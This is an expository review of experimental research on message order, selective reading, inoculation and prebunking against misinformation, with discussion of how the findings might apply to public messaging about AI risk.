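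The reversal under free choice began with the first articles, which shifted opinion about as much as they did in the other groups. That opinion then seems to have influenced what people read. In each of the two middle sessions, participants who had started with the inequality articles chose about one more article for universal coverage than against it. Those who had started with the cost articles chose 0.7 to 0.8 more articles against it than for it. Psychologists call this selective exposure, or selective reading when the material is text. It need not be deliberate, since a headline that agrees with what someone already thinks may look more interesting.

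Their certainty also rose, from 3.34 to 4.44 among participants who started with the inequality articles and from 3.30 to 4.15 among those who started with the cost articles. The paper describes the certainty scale as five-point in one place and seven-point in another, so the size of these increases is hard to judge. Certainty did not change significantly among participants who read only nonpolitical articles.

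When they finally read the opposing articles, participants with free choice rated them as less effective, but participants who had read nonpolitical articles in the middle sessions did not. Opinions in the free-choice groups moved by only 0.37 and 0.21 points after reading the opposing articles, and neither change was statistically significant.

This is a looser kind of primacy than in Miller and Campbell's study, because the groups finished with different information and could reasonably hold different beliefs. Still, anyone who knew their reading was one-sided should allow for it.

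### How much of this was selective reading?

The random assignment shows that access to the articles prevented the change of sides. It is less clear whether this was because people chose more articles that favored the first side. Participants with a choice opened about eight articles per session, but on average little more than one of them discussed health care in terms of inequality or cost. Over both middle sessions combined, they read roughly two more articles for the first side than for the other. The repetition groups read eight extra articles for the first side, but the difference in final opinion was only about a quarter larger.

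Druckman and colleagues also tested whether reading choices explained the final opinions. Opinion after the first session predicted opinion after the last with a coefficient of 0.41. Adding people's reading choices to the model reduced this only to 0.40, and those choices predicted final opinion weakly. If selective reading had accounted for most of the link between early and final opinion, one would expect a larger reduction.

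Another possibility is that reading about a subject again makes people surer of whatever they already think. One group read an article from each side in the first session and then chose freely what to read next. They chose about equally from both sides and their opinions hardly moved, but their certainty still rose from 3.42 to 4.10. The rise therefore seems to have come from spending more time on the subject, whether or not the reading was one-sided. The experiment could not separate these explanations because the researchers did not manipulate certainty independently.

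The evidence that the first frame outlasted the opposing one under free choice is firmer for the cost articles than for the inequality articles. Among participants who started with the inequality articles and then chose what to read, final support was 5.19, not significantly higher than the control group's 4.95. Each free-choice group had only about 44 people, except for a larger one that read about neither side at the start.

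At the end of the study, participants could leave an email address to receive more information about health care. Those who had started with one side and then seen it repeated, or chosen their own reading, were less likely to do so. The first frame also influenced opinions on immigration and taxes. That influence, too, lasted in the repetition and free-choice groups and reversed in the groups with nonpolitical reading. If opinions about AI worked the same way, a first article about extinction risk might also influence a reader's views on related questions, such as whether governments should regulate chatbots.

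### Whether it would happen with AI

Participants in the health care study were well informed about politics, and 68% were Democrats. They had articles available on a laboratory computer and were free to read nothing, but they had less to distract them than someone with a phone. Druckman and colleagues suspected the results would have differed for an issue people cared less about, because people with weak opinions read less selectively, if they read about it at all.

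As Jain's poll suggested, catastrophic risk from AI is probably that kind of issue for many people. If they hear a warning and read nothing more, they resemble the participants who read about 3-D films, and a rebuttal a few weeks later might well influence them more than the warning did. People whom the first message made curious enough to read more would be the most likely to keep their first opinion. An average over the whole population could hide this difference between the two groups.

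Druckman and colleagues also report a small study from a real election, with a much longer delay. In May 2010, 48 Illinois voters saw a mock-up of the campaign website of either Jan Schakowsky or Joel Pollak, who were running against each other for Congress. Five months later, 57% of those who had seen Schakowsky's site said they had looked for information about her, compared with 24% of those who had seen Pollak's. For Pollak, 9% of those who had seen Schakowsky's site said they had looked for information about him, compared with 68% of those who had seen his. Voters who had looked for more about the candidate whose site they saw changed their voting intentions by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale, and the others by 1.5 points. The websites were randomly assigned, so they probably influenced what voters looked up. But voters chose whether to look, and those who did may have been less inclined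 to change their minds anyway.

### When to reply, and how often

Someone answering a first message has to decide how soon to reply and how often to repeat the reply. In *Counterframing Effects* (2013), Chong and Druckman tested experimentally whether the best choices depend on how strongly people hold their opinions.

The health care results suggest that the best time to reply depends on what people have read since the first message. If they have read nothing, a late reply has the advantage of being fresh, though its effect will presumably fade too. If they have been reading about the subject, they will be surer of their opinion and think less of the opposing case by the time a late reply reaches them. A speaker who cannot tell which audience they have would do better to reply early. A reply might also last longer if people see it more than once, because repetition made the participants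 in the health care study more certain.

The earliest possible reply comes in the same sitting as the message. In the health care study, participants who read one article from each side in the first session did not differ significantly from the control group, and their average opinion had barely changed three weeks later. Those who could then choose their own articles read evenly from both sides. A first exposure that includes both cases may therefore prevent the slant in later reading as well as the immediate shift in opinion. However, this result comes from one group of 43 people and a headline page that offered the same number of articles for each side.

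### Solar geoengineering, a similar case

Most Americans had some view of health care long before 2010, so a closer parallel to a first exposure to AI risk is stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the Earth by releasing sunlight-reflecting particles high in the atmosphere. Hardly anyone outside the field has heard of it, the possible harms are very large, and experts disagree about it. In *Public Response to Solar Geoengineering*, Bolsen, Palm and Luke (2023) tested how first messages about the proposal affected roughly 2,000 Americans in October 2022.

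The researchers analysed 71 news articles, of which 87% mentioned the risks, and based their messages on the most common arguments. Every participant read a neutral description of the technology. One group read nothing else. Another also read that it was safe, cheap and comparable to the natural effect of volcanoes. A negative message said that it was unproven and unpredictable, and might distract society from cutting emissions. A second negative message, intended to be stronger, compared the technology to the story of Hansel and Gretel, used phrases such as "rogue actors" and "hack the planet", and suggested that oil companies might support it for profit.

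Five days later, 90% of the participants returned. A randomly chosen half read only a reminder of what the technology was and a sentence about a proposed balloon flight to study it. The others read that leading American scientists recommended research. The table gives each group's support on a seven-point scale, compared with people who had received only neutral information up to that point.

| First message | Immediately | After five days, reminder only | After five days, with scientists' recommendation |
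|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral description only | 0 | 0 | +0.14 |
| Positive | +0.30 | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| Negative | −1.04 | 0.00 | −0.18 |
| Strong negative | −1.17 | −0.33 | −0.10 |

At first, the negative messages had three or four times as much effect as the positive one. After five days without further argument, the ordinary negative message no longer affected support. The strong one still lowered support, but by less than a third as much as before. Participants who had read the strong message also remained more likely to think the technology could have dangerous side effects, threaten national security and distract society from a permanent solution.

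Bolsen and colleagues tested for effects only in the direction they had predicted, which makes it easier to find a significant result. The remaining drop in support after the strong negative message would still be significant in a stricter test that allowed for effects in either direction, but the drops in support for research and for the balloon flight would not.

The effect of the positive message may also have lasted better than it seems. Its effect on support was no longer significant after five days, but the estimate had fallen only from 0.30 to 0.18. The participants had been divided again, which left about 200 people in each group instead of 500, too few to detect an effect of 0.18 reliably. The data are consistent both with the effect having disappeared and with no fading at all. The effect of the ordinary negative message clearly faded, from more than a point to almost exactly zero.

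The strong negative message differed from the ordinary one in its story, its vocabulary and its claim about oil companies. Any of these might explain why its effect lasted longer, so the result doesn't show that emotion was the reason. Participants could also look things up during the five days. Bolsen and colleagues did not record whether they did, so a frightening message might have lasted because it led people to search for more information online.

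The scientists' recommendation made little difference by itself. Among people who had previously read only the neutral description, it raised support by 0.14 points, which could be due to chance. Among people who read the recommendation after either negative message, support was no longer significantly below the baseline. Bolsen and colleagues had predicted this because they expected the opposing messages to cancel out. But the ordinary negative message had lost its effect on support even among people who never saw the recommendation, so canceling out can't explain the result for that message.

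A better way to test whether a first message weakens the next one is to compare people who read the same first message and then either did or did not read the recommendation. The recommendation changed support by +0.02 points after the positive message, −0.19 after the ordinary negative one and +0.24 after the strong negative one. If early warnings made people resist later reassurance, the recommendation should have been less effective after the strong warning, but its estimated effect was largest there. The groups were so small that none of these changes is distinguishable from zero.

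The more specific beliefs are just as hard to interpret. Among people who had read the ordinary negative message, those who later read the scientists' recommendation still differed from the baseline on five of eight beliefs, always in the negative direction. Those who read only the reminder differed on one. After the strong negative message, however, the recommendation reduced the number of lasting negative beliefs from three to one. Chance is a more likely explanation for at least some of this than the recommendation reminding people of the objections they had read, since that should have happened after both messages.

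Messages that agreed seemed to reinforce each other. People who read the positive message and then the recommendation supported research 0.28 points more than the baseline group and the balloon flight 0.32 points more, although the recommendation alone had almost no effect on either. Bolsen and colleagues did not reverse the order of the messages, so their experiment shows how long a first message's effect lasts but cannot measure an order effect.

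### Two theories of when a new explanation replaces an old one

Economists have built mathematical models of persuasion in which a speaker offers an explanation of known facts and a listener decides whether to accept it. Different assumptions about that decision lead to different conclusions about who benefits from speaking first.

Burkovskaya and Starkov (2026), in *Causal Persuasion*, assume that a listener who already has an explanation will not accept another until something disproves the old one. In their model, speakers cannot falsify data, but they can choose which facts to bring to the listener's attention. A careful listener accepts a causal claim only if the known facts rule out every rival explanation.

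Their main example concerns an employee who knows that people with an MBA earn more. Suppose the degree has no effect on pay, but able people with good social skills earn more and are more likely to get an MBA. A business school wants the employee to believe that the degree raises earnings, so it draws the employee's attention to work experience. Experience and MBAs are unrelated in the population, but they are related among people who earn the same. If the employee knows only about experience, education and pay, the only explanation that fits this pattern is that experience and education both raise pay, so the school has used a true fact to persuade the employee of something false.

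The employer tries to correct the mistake by pointing out that ability affects both education and pay. The employee still believes that the degree raises pay, because MBAs and pay are related even among equally able people. The employer must also mention social skills, and in a more realistic case would have to mention every other common cause. Burkovskaya and Starkov conclude that it is often much easier to establish a causal link than to rule one out.

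This gives the first speaker an advantage, but not always because of the order. In the MBA example, the employee would reach the same conclusion from the same facts in any order, and the advantage belongs to whoever claims that a cause exists. Order matters when the facts fit two explanations equally well, since the listener then has no reason to give up the first one. Burkovskaya and Starkov show that a listener's explanation can be disproved only if it gets some causal connection wrong, not if it merely leaves things out.

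In *Using Models to Persuade*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) model a listener who prefers whichever explanation makes the known facts less surprising, given what the listener believed beforehand. The existing explanation therefore has no special protection and can lose even if it is true. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that when events are partly random, the true explanation may fit them poorly, and a wrong one that accounts for every detail often wins.

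A numerical example shows how this can favour the last speaker. Suppose a listener gives an AI catastrophe a 20% chance and has just read about a series of accidents involving AI systems. A worried speaker says that such accidents were certain to happen if a catastrophe is coming and had only a 1 in 16 chance of happening otherwise. The fit of this explanation is the overall probability it gives to the accidents:

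0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/16 = 0.25.

If the listener accepts the first explanation, Bayes' rule raises the probability of catastrophe to 0.2 ÷ 0.25, or 80%. A reassuring speaker replies that accidents like these happen only in an industry that will find and repair its faults in time. This explanation makes the accidents certain if there will be no catastrophe and impossible if there will be one. Its fit is 0.8, compared with 0.25 for the first explanation, so the listener prefers it and the probability of catastrophe falls to zero.

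If the reassuring speaker goes first, the worried speaker needs an explanation with a fit above 0.8, and the original one's fit is too low. A milder version, in which the accidents were certain if a catastrophe is coming and slightly more than 75% likely otherwise, fits just well enough. The listener accepts it, but their estimate of the probability of catastrophe rises only to a little under 25%. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, the better an explanation fits, the less it can change what people believe.

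The listener in this example ends at zero if the reassuring speaker goes last and at almost 25% if the worried speaker does. The last speaker has an advantage because they can adapt to the rival explanation after hearing it. If both speakers had to use fixed texts, the listener would accept the better-fitting explanation in either order.

The theories differ over whether a new explanation must disprove the old one or only fit the facts better. Either process could shape beliefs about catastrophic risk from AI, since no past AI catastrophe exists to settle the argument and people can read the same accidents as a warning or a reassurance. Burkovskaya and Starkov cite experiments that give some support to the rival assumption, that a better fit is enough. In one, many participants relied only on the best-fitting explanation. In another, some participants chose by fit, while others couldn't tell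 which explanation was right and prepared for the worst case.

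## How inoculation works and how long it lasts

Someone who speaks first can also use inoculation, which means answering the other side's objections before they are raised. In the early 1960s William McGuire, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, drew a fairly literal comparison with medical inoculation and proposed that answering objections in advance protects a belief better than adding arguments in its favour.

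### McGuire's theory

McGuire started with beliefs that almost nobody disputes, such as that everyone should see a doctor once a year. He assumed that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them, which takes no effort when everyone agrees. They end up very confident in these beliefs but unable to defend them. McGuire compared them to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who stays healthy until the first serious infection.

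An inoculating message begins by mentioning that some people attack a belief that readers hold. This makes readers feel that the belief is less safe than they thought, a feeling psychologists call threat. The message then states an objection in a weak form, without evidence, for example that yearly check-ups would swamp medical facilities, and refutes it in detail. When readers later meet the same objection at full strength, they have an answer ready. They should also have more reasons of their own for the belief, because the threat prompted them to look for some.

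The theory therefore predicts that a ready answer helps only against the objection it answers, while a search for reasons should also help against objections the message never mentioned. Under the theory, supportive arguments might do little by themselves because readers who think a belief is obviously true see no point in studying the evidence for it.

### The experiments on health beliefs

In 1961 McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis reported that refuting objections in advance protected such beliefs better than supportive arguments did, at least when the later attack used the same objections. McGuire's companion experiment, reported in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), compared more kinds of defence and varied whether the defence came before or after the attack.

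The 168 participants were students who thought they were taking a test of analytical ability. They read passages of about 600 words on four health beliefs: that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray, brush their teeth after every meal and see a doctor once a year, and that penicillin had almost always done good. A supportive passage developed two arguments for the belief. A refutational passage mentioned two objections and refuted them. An attack used supposedly factual evidence to develop two objections, either the ones the student had seen refuted or new ones. Afterwards the students rated their agreement with the beliefs on a 15-point scale.

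Students who read nothing about a belief averaged 12.44, and those who read only an attack averaged 9.94. The table gives the averages for those who read both a defence and an attack.

| Defence | Objections in the attack | Defence before attack | Defence after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive arguments | New | 10.54 | 10.42 |
| Refutation | Same as refuted | 12.16 | 12.31 |
| Refutation | New | 9.96 | 9.62 |
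| Support, then refutation | Same as refuted | 11.68 | 12.18 |
| Support, then refutation | New | 11.30 | 11.81 |
| Refutation, then support | Same as refuted | 11.35 | 12.20 |
| Refutation, then support | New | 11.19 | 11.50 |

An attack alone lowered the students' belief by 2.50 points. Refuting the same objections beforehand prevented almost nine tenths of that loss, while supportive arguments prevented about a quarter, which could be due to chance. Refutation alone did not protect against new objections, because it had given the students answers only to the ones they had already seen.

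McGuire suspected that these students had not had time to think of further reasons, because the attack came within minutes. In two earlier experiments, with gaps of two days and a week, refutation had also protected people against new objections. He proposed that this broader protection grows for a while and then fades. Students who read both kinds of defence resisted new objections fairly well, which supports his explanation. The supportive passage gave them reasons, so they didn't need to search for their own, and the refutation had given them cause to pay attention.

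Supportive arguments gave the least protection against later attacks, although they were the only defence that significantly raised belief beforehand, to 13.48. A researcher who measured opinion only before the attacks would therefore have recommended them.

McGuire doubted that all of this would hold for openly disputed beliefs. People who know that others disagree with them already have a motive to study supportive arguments, and they may prefer to avoid refutations that remind them of opposing arguments. Catastrophic risk from AI is openly disputed, and a newcomer may have no belief about it to protect, so anyone who wants to inoculate them has to supply the belief first.

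### A fact about climate science and a misleading petition

In an experiment reported in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) asked 2,167 Americans, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Average estimates were initially a little over 70%. Some participants then saw a pie chart showing the figure as 97%.

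To choose the opposing message, the researchers asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to judge six common misleading statements. The claim that scientists disagree was both the most familiar and the most convincing, so they used a real petition. Its website says that more than 31,000 American scientists have signed a statement saying there is no evidence that human emissions will catastrophically heat the atmosphere.

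Two groups read an inoculation between the chart and the petition. The general version warned that politically motivated groups use misleading tactics to suggest that scientists disagree, and repeated that there is virtually no disagreement. The detailed version added that fewer than 1% of the petition's signatories had a background in climate science, and that the names included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls.

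| What participants read, in order | Change in estimated agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing relevant (a word puzzle) | +0.4 |
| Chart | +19.7 |
| Petition | −9.0 |
| Chart, petition | −0.5 |
| Chart, general inoculation, petition | +6.5 |
| Chart, general and detailed inoculation, petition | +12.7 |

Without an inoculation, the petition cancelled the effect of the chart. It lowered belief by about 20 points when it followed the chart, compared with 9 by itself. Hogarth and Einhorn's formula predicts this, since a belief that has just risen has further to fall. The general inoculation preserved about a third of the chart's effect, and the detailed one about two thirds.

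Inoculation may explain only part of this benefit. The general version repeated the message of the chart, so participants who read it saw the consensus stated twice before they saw the petition. No group saw the consensus twice without a warning, so some of the benefit may have come from repetition. The experiment also had no group that read the refutation after the petition, so it cannot show that the refutation worked because it came first.

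The detailed version had an unusually easy target. A petition signed by Charles Darwin is simple to discredit, and the 97% figure gives the reader a correct answer to replace the false one. Most sceptical arguments about AI risk can't be settled by checking a fact such as who signed a petition. If someone argues that customers keep powerful companies roughly in line, for example, a reply may or may not be persuasive.

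### Inoculation against a technique

A message such as the one about the petition protects people against one claim, and its author has to know in advance which claim they will meet. The alternative is to teach people to recognise a manipulative technique, such as scapegoating or a false choice, in any subject. The teacher then doesn't have to decide which side of a dispute is right. A lesson on false choices would apply both to a speaker who says we must halt all AI research or die and to one who says we must race ahead or hand the future to China.

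Inoculation can also be passive or active. In passive inoculation, people read or watch a refutation that someone else has prepared. In active inoculation, they produce some of the material themselves. For example, players of the online game *Bad News* invent and spread misinformation in a simulated social network, where humorous examples make the tricks easy to see.

*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested passive inoculation against five manipulation techniques: emotionally manipulative language, incoherent arguments, false choices, scapegoating and personal attacks. For each technique, a video of about 90 seconds warned viewers about it, explained it and illustrated it with harmless examples, such as one from the cartoon *Family Guy*. In six experiments, 6,464 Americans watched either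 one of these videos or one about freezer burn. They then rated ten invented social media posts, about half of which used the technique being tested.

Researchers usually report such results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. If a test's standard deviation is 20 points, a *d* of 0.5 means that one group averages 10 points higher. In the first five experiments, the videos improved people's ability to tell posts that used the technique from posts that did not, with a *d* of 0.28 to 0.68. The gains were smaller for judging which posts were trustworthy (0.10 to 0.32) and for choosing which to share (0.10 to 0.22), and some of these smaller gains could be due to chance.

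The researchers then ran the videos on emotional language and false choices as YouTube ads. Nearly a million people watched one of them for at least 30 seconds. Within a day, YouTube showed some of these viewers a headline and asked which technique, if any, it contained. It asked similar users who had not seen an ad the same question. Across the 22,632 answers, the viewers did about 5% better. The effect size for two proportions, Cohen's *h*, was 0.09, just below the 0.10 that the researchers had set beforehand as the smallest effect of interest. If half of the users who had not seen an ad answered correctly, an *h* of 0.09 would mean between four and five more correct answers per hundred people.

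That effect is much weaker than in the laboratory, though at about five cents a view the videos may still be worth the money. The true effect may be even weaker, because viewers could skip the advertisement, and those who watched it for 30 seconds may have been more attentive than the comparison group. Every test headline also contained one of the two techniques, so the results don't show whether viewers had become more discerning or only more suspicious.

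People answering a multiple-choice question also know that there may be something to find, a hint they don't get in ordinary use. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether people apply the lesson unprompted and found that inoculation had limited effect, in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*. A British experiment had more encouraging results. In *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023) showed 2,430 people real misinformation in a simulated social network and recorded what they did with it. Inoculation reduced engagement with these posts more than labels marking them as false did.

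### What the pooled results add

A 2010 meta-analysis statistically combined the results of 54 tests of McGuire's theory. Inoculation protected beliefs better than supportive arguments or no message, as McGuire had claimed. Contrary to his 1961 experiment, refuting some objections protected beliefs about equally well against those objections and others. Protection was the same whether the attack came immediately or after a moderate delay, and it declined after about two weeks. There was no sign of the early growth in protection that McGuire had proposed.

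The evidence on misinformation is newer and harder to summarise in one number. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a 2023 meta-analysis, became a standard reference and is cited in an American Psychological Association consensus statement. In August 2025, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) amended the meta-analysis's description of their methods in *Correction*. Among other changes, they said that they had included quasi-experimental studies as well as randomized trials. Two weeks later, *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) raised "serious concerns" about the analysis. Its pooled figures are therefore a poor basis for predicting a particular message's effect. Other meta-analyses have since found that inoculation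 helps people tell misinformation from sound information, and that refuting specific content works better than teaching a technique.

### How quickly the protection fades

The YouTube test ended after a day. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments, with a total of 11,759 participants, that followed people for about a month. The experiments compared a text about the climate petition, the *Bad News* game and the video on emotional language. Some participants also received a booster message after eight or nine days. The table gives the effect of each format as Cohen's *d*, where positive numbers mean more resistance.

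| Format | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on one claim | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game on six techniques | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video on one technique | 0.30 | Not given for the final experiment | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text's effect fell by about half in the first eight days and comparatively little in the next three weeks. If it had kept halving every eight days, it would have fallen to about 0.07 by day 29, but the actual figure was four times as large. This pattern resembles the forgetting curve behind Miller and Campbell's explanation of order effects. However, different people answered at each date, the margins of error are wide, and one of the study's statistical methods gave only weak support for any remaining effect at day 29.

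The data don't show whether the game has a small lasting effect or none. The results for the video are mixed. In the last and most thorough experiment, the video kept about 78% of its original effect for 29 days without a booster, but Maertens and colleagues also report that the effect of the videos lost significance within two weeks without one. They suspect that answering test questions may act as a booster, which would make inoculation look more durable in studies than it is among people who aren't tested.

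Maertens and colleagues think inoculation fades mainly because people forget the message. McGuire had emphasized motivation, the wish to defend a belief that seems under threat. To compare the explanations, Maertens's team tested what participants remembered of the message and asked how motivated they were to resist misinformation. Memory consistently predicted resistance better than motivation did. Repeating the text or playing a second version of the game also improved memory without increasing motivation.

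The video experiment used three boosters. One repeated the original video, one reminded people of the danger of misinformation without explaining the technique again, and one explained the technique without mentioning the danger. After 29 days, the effect was 0.23 for people who had received no booster, 0.25 for those who saw the video again, 0.26 for those reminded of the danger, and 0.44 for those who had the technique explained again. The reminder of the danger therefore added almost nothing to the effect.

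That supports the emphasis on memory, but two results don't fit it well. The booster game clearly improved memory but had no significant effect on how reliable people found misinformation. Repeating the video improved memory slightly more than the explanation did, but protected people less. Remembering a lesson may be necessary but not sufficient for using it. The reminder meant to increase motivation failed to do so, so these results don't show what effect greater motivation would have.

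Despite these doubts, a single refutation gives some protection for weeks. People who want the protection to last longer should expect to repeat the content, because a vague reminder to be on guard is not enough.

### Whether the warning is needed

The initial threat is important in McGuire's theory because it is supposed to prompt people to search for reasons. There is little evidence for this. The 2010 meta-analysis found no significant increase in resistance when people felt more threatened, and the reminder of danger in the video experiment was ineffective.

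In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) tested prebunking about election fraud with and without a warning. In January 2023, they gave one group of Americans information about the measures that protect elections, a second group the same information after a warning that people might try to mislead them, and a third group an unrelated text. The information increased confidence in elections and reduced belief in fraud, but these effects were statistically significant only without the warning. The difference between the two versions was too small to measure reliably, so the warning may not have weakened the effects. The warning did help people distinguish true from false statements about fraud.

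Carey and colleagues conclude that the new facts produced most of the effect. If so, much of what researchers call inoculation may be ordinary teaching done early. Someone who explains and answers an objection to the case for AI risk would not need to warn that sinister people are about to raise it. Leaving out the warning would also be fairer to the many people who raise such objections in good faith.

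### Before, during or after

The usual argument for prebunking is that preventing a false belief is easier than removing one. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a research review, takes this view and says that inoculation is likely to work better than correction after exposure. McGuire had predicted that a defence would work better after an attack, because an attack on a belief people had never questioned would shock them into taking the defence seriously. His results show no clear advantage either way. Where students read both kinds of defence, the average was 11.93 when the defence came after the attack and 11.40 when it came before, a difference that chance could explain.

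The cleanest test of timing gave people the same correction at different times. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media and asked how accurate each one was. One group saw the word "true" or "false" just before each headline, another saw it alongside the headline, and a third saw it just after rating the headline. A control group saw no labels. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without labels.

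Labels that came after the headline reduced mistakes by 25.3% compared with the control group, and labels alongside it reduced them by 8.6%. Labels that came before it made little difference, as mistakes rose by 6.6% in one experiment and fell by 5.7% in the other.

Brashier and colleagues suggest that a label works best as feedback. People who have just judged a headline learn from finding out whether they were right, and the surprise helps them remember the answer. People who know in advance that a headline is false may hardly read it, and so have nothing to connect the label to. The result also fits poorly with Miller and Campbell's account of timing, which predicts that the first of two opposing messages will have more influence when they arrive together and people make their judgement a week later. Here the second message had much more influence.

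However, a one-word label is very different from inoculation, because it contains no objection or refutation and gives people no answer to practise. *Understanding the impact of persuasion techniques in climate change mis- and disinformation* notes that people use "prebunking" loosely for such warnings and labels as well as for inoculation proper. The headline experiment shows that "false" is more useful after a claim than before it, but not whether the same is true of a 600-word refutation.

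Comparisons that used fuller corrections point in the same direction, though less strongly. *A comparison of prebunking and debunking interventions for implied versus explicit misinformation* (Tay, Hurlstone and colleagues, 2022) found that both approaches reduced people's reliance on misinformation and that debunking generally reduced it more. A later experiment with 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland used misinformation about climate change and COVID-19. Both approaches worked in almost every case, and debunking worked slightly better. In that experiment the prebunk described common misleading strategies, so the two messages may have differed in content as well as timing.

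*Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation* (2025) measured people's attitudes and intentions, which are closer to what matters in a public argument than whether they can label a claim correctly. In two experiments with 657 and 427 participants, corrections given after the misinformation worked best, and corrections given before it had no significant effect on either. Negative misinformation was especially hard to undo.

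The evidence for prebunking looks better in the election research. Before the 2022 American midterm elections, Carey and colleagues also compared two corrections, one describing how officials would protect the coming vote and the other quoting Republicans who had rejected Donald Trump's claims of fraud in 2020. The share of people who thought Joe Biden had been the rightful winner was 71.8% in the control group, 75.4% among those who read about security and 76.1% among those who read the Republicans' statements.

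Over the next two to three months, the security information gained a slight advantage. In December it still reduced some beliefs about fraud, while most effects of the Republicans' statements were no longer detectable. When the researchers ran a similar comparison in Brazil in February 2023, the security information also had more consistent immediate effects. But the two messages differed in content, sources and which election they focused on. Americans had also been hearing about election fraud for two years by late 2022, so the prebunk was not their first exposure to the subject.

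The belief that earlier is better therefore has little support if it means that a refutation works better before a message than after it. In most of the direct comparisons, the later correction did at least as well. Recency may explain some of this, since a correction that follows the misinformation is usually the last thing people read before they answer, a concern McGuire raised in 1961. But recency can't explain the result of the headline experiment, where people answered a week later.

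These experiments are designed to deliver the correction to everyone, which removes one advantage of prebunking. Outside the laboratory, many people who see a misleading claim never see the correction. An answer included in the first message reaches everyone who sees that message, even if it works less well per person. As a rough illustration, if a prebunk removes 30% of a false belief and reaches everyone, while a debunk removes 50% and reaches half, the prebunk removes 30% overall and the debunk 25%.

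*Debunking*, a meta-analysis of experiments with 6,878 participants, found that corrections had large effects but left part of the false belief in place. Corrections worked less well when people had thought of their own reasons to support the misinformation. If people think of more such reasons over time, that is another argument, besides Druckman's health care study, for replying soon after a message.

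## Whether prebunking improves judgement or only adds distrust

People who stop believing false news may have learned to recognise it, or they may have become less willing to believe any news. Many early tests of the inoculation games focused on players' ratings of how reliable false headlines were, and those ratings fall in both cases. The difference matters a lot for people new to AI risk, because a first message that made them distrust everything they heard later would lead them to reject good arguments as well as bad ones.

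### Hits and false alarms

Suppose a reader judges 100 true headlines and 100 false ones. Accepting a true headline is a hit, and accepting a false one is a false alarm. The table gives invented results for this reader before a lesson on misinformation and two possible sets of results after it.

| | Hits | False alarms | False headlines rejected | Correct answers out of 200 | Discernment (*d*′) | Response bias (*B*″) |
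|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 80 | 40 | 60 | 140 | 1.09 | −0.45 |
| After, if only more suspicious | 60 | 20 | 80 | 140 | 1.09 | +0.45 |
| After, if more discerning | 80 | 20 | 80 | 160 | 1.68 | 0 |

The reader rejects 80 false headlines after either lesson, so counting only those would make the lessons look equally successful. But the reader who becomes more suspicious also rejects 20 more true headlines and gives no more correct answers than before. Added suspicion does more harm in ordinary life, because most people see more true news than false. With 90 true headlines and 10 false ones, the same reader would judge 78 correctly before the lesson, 62 after becoming more suspicious and 80 after becoming more discerning.

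Signal detection theory separates better judgement from added distrust. It assumes that every headline gives the reader some impression of truth, and that the reader accepts the headline if this impression is strong enough to pass a threshold. True headlines make a stronger impression on average, but some false headlines make a stronger impression than some true ones. Discernment is the distance between the average impressions made by true and false headlines, and response bias is the reader's general tendency to accept or reject headlines. A reader who raises the threshold rejects more headlines of both kinds without getting better at telling them apart.

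The simplest measure of discernment is

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. When people answer on a rating scale, researchers can treat each point on the scale as a possible threshold, plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at each one, and measure the area under the resulting curve (AUC). This is roughly the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true headline above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The index of response bias, *B*″, runs from −1 for someone who accepts everything to +1 for someone who rejects everything.

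### The reanalysis of the games

*Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) applied these measures to data from five earlier papers. Four tested *Bad News*, and the fifth tested *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation. The table shows the results for six groups of players.

| Group | AUC before and after | *B*″ before and after |
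|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 13,564 players | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 96 players | 0.73, 0.75 (not significant) | 0.07, 0.24 |
| *Bad News*, 58 players | 0.88, 0.88 (not significant) | −0.16, 0.14 |
| *Bad News*, 54 players | 0.74, 0.77 (not significant) | 0.05, 0.20 |
| *Go Viral!*, 1,771 players | 0.89, 0.90 | 0.03, 0.13 |
| *Go Viral!*, 151 players | 0.86, 0.89 | 0.05, 0.21 |

Response bias rose significantly in all six groups, while discernment rose by 0.03 at most. In the last experiment, the control group's discernment also rose, from 0.84 to 0.86, so very little of the gain was due to the game. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that, where the true and false items were comparable, the games made people more inclined to call news false but no better at telling true news from false.

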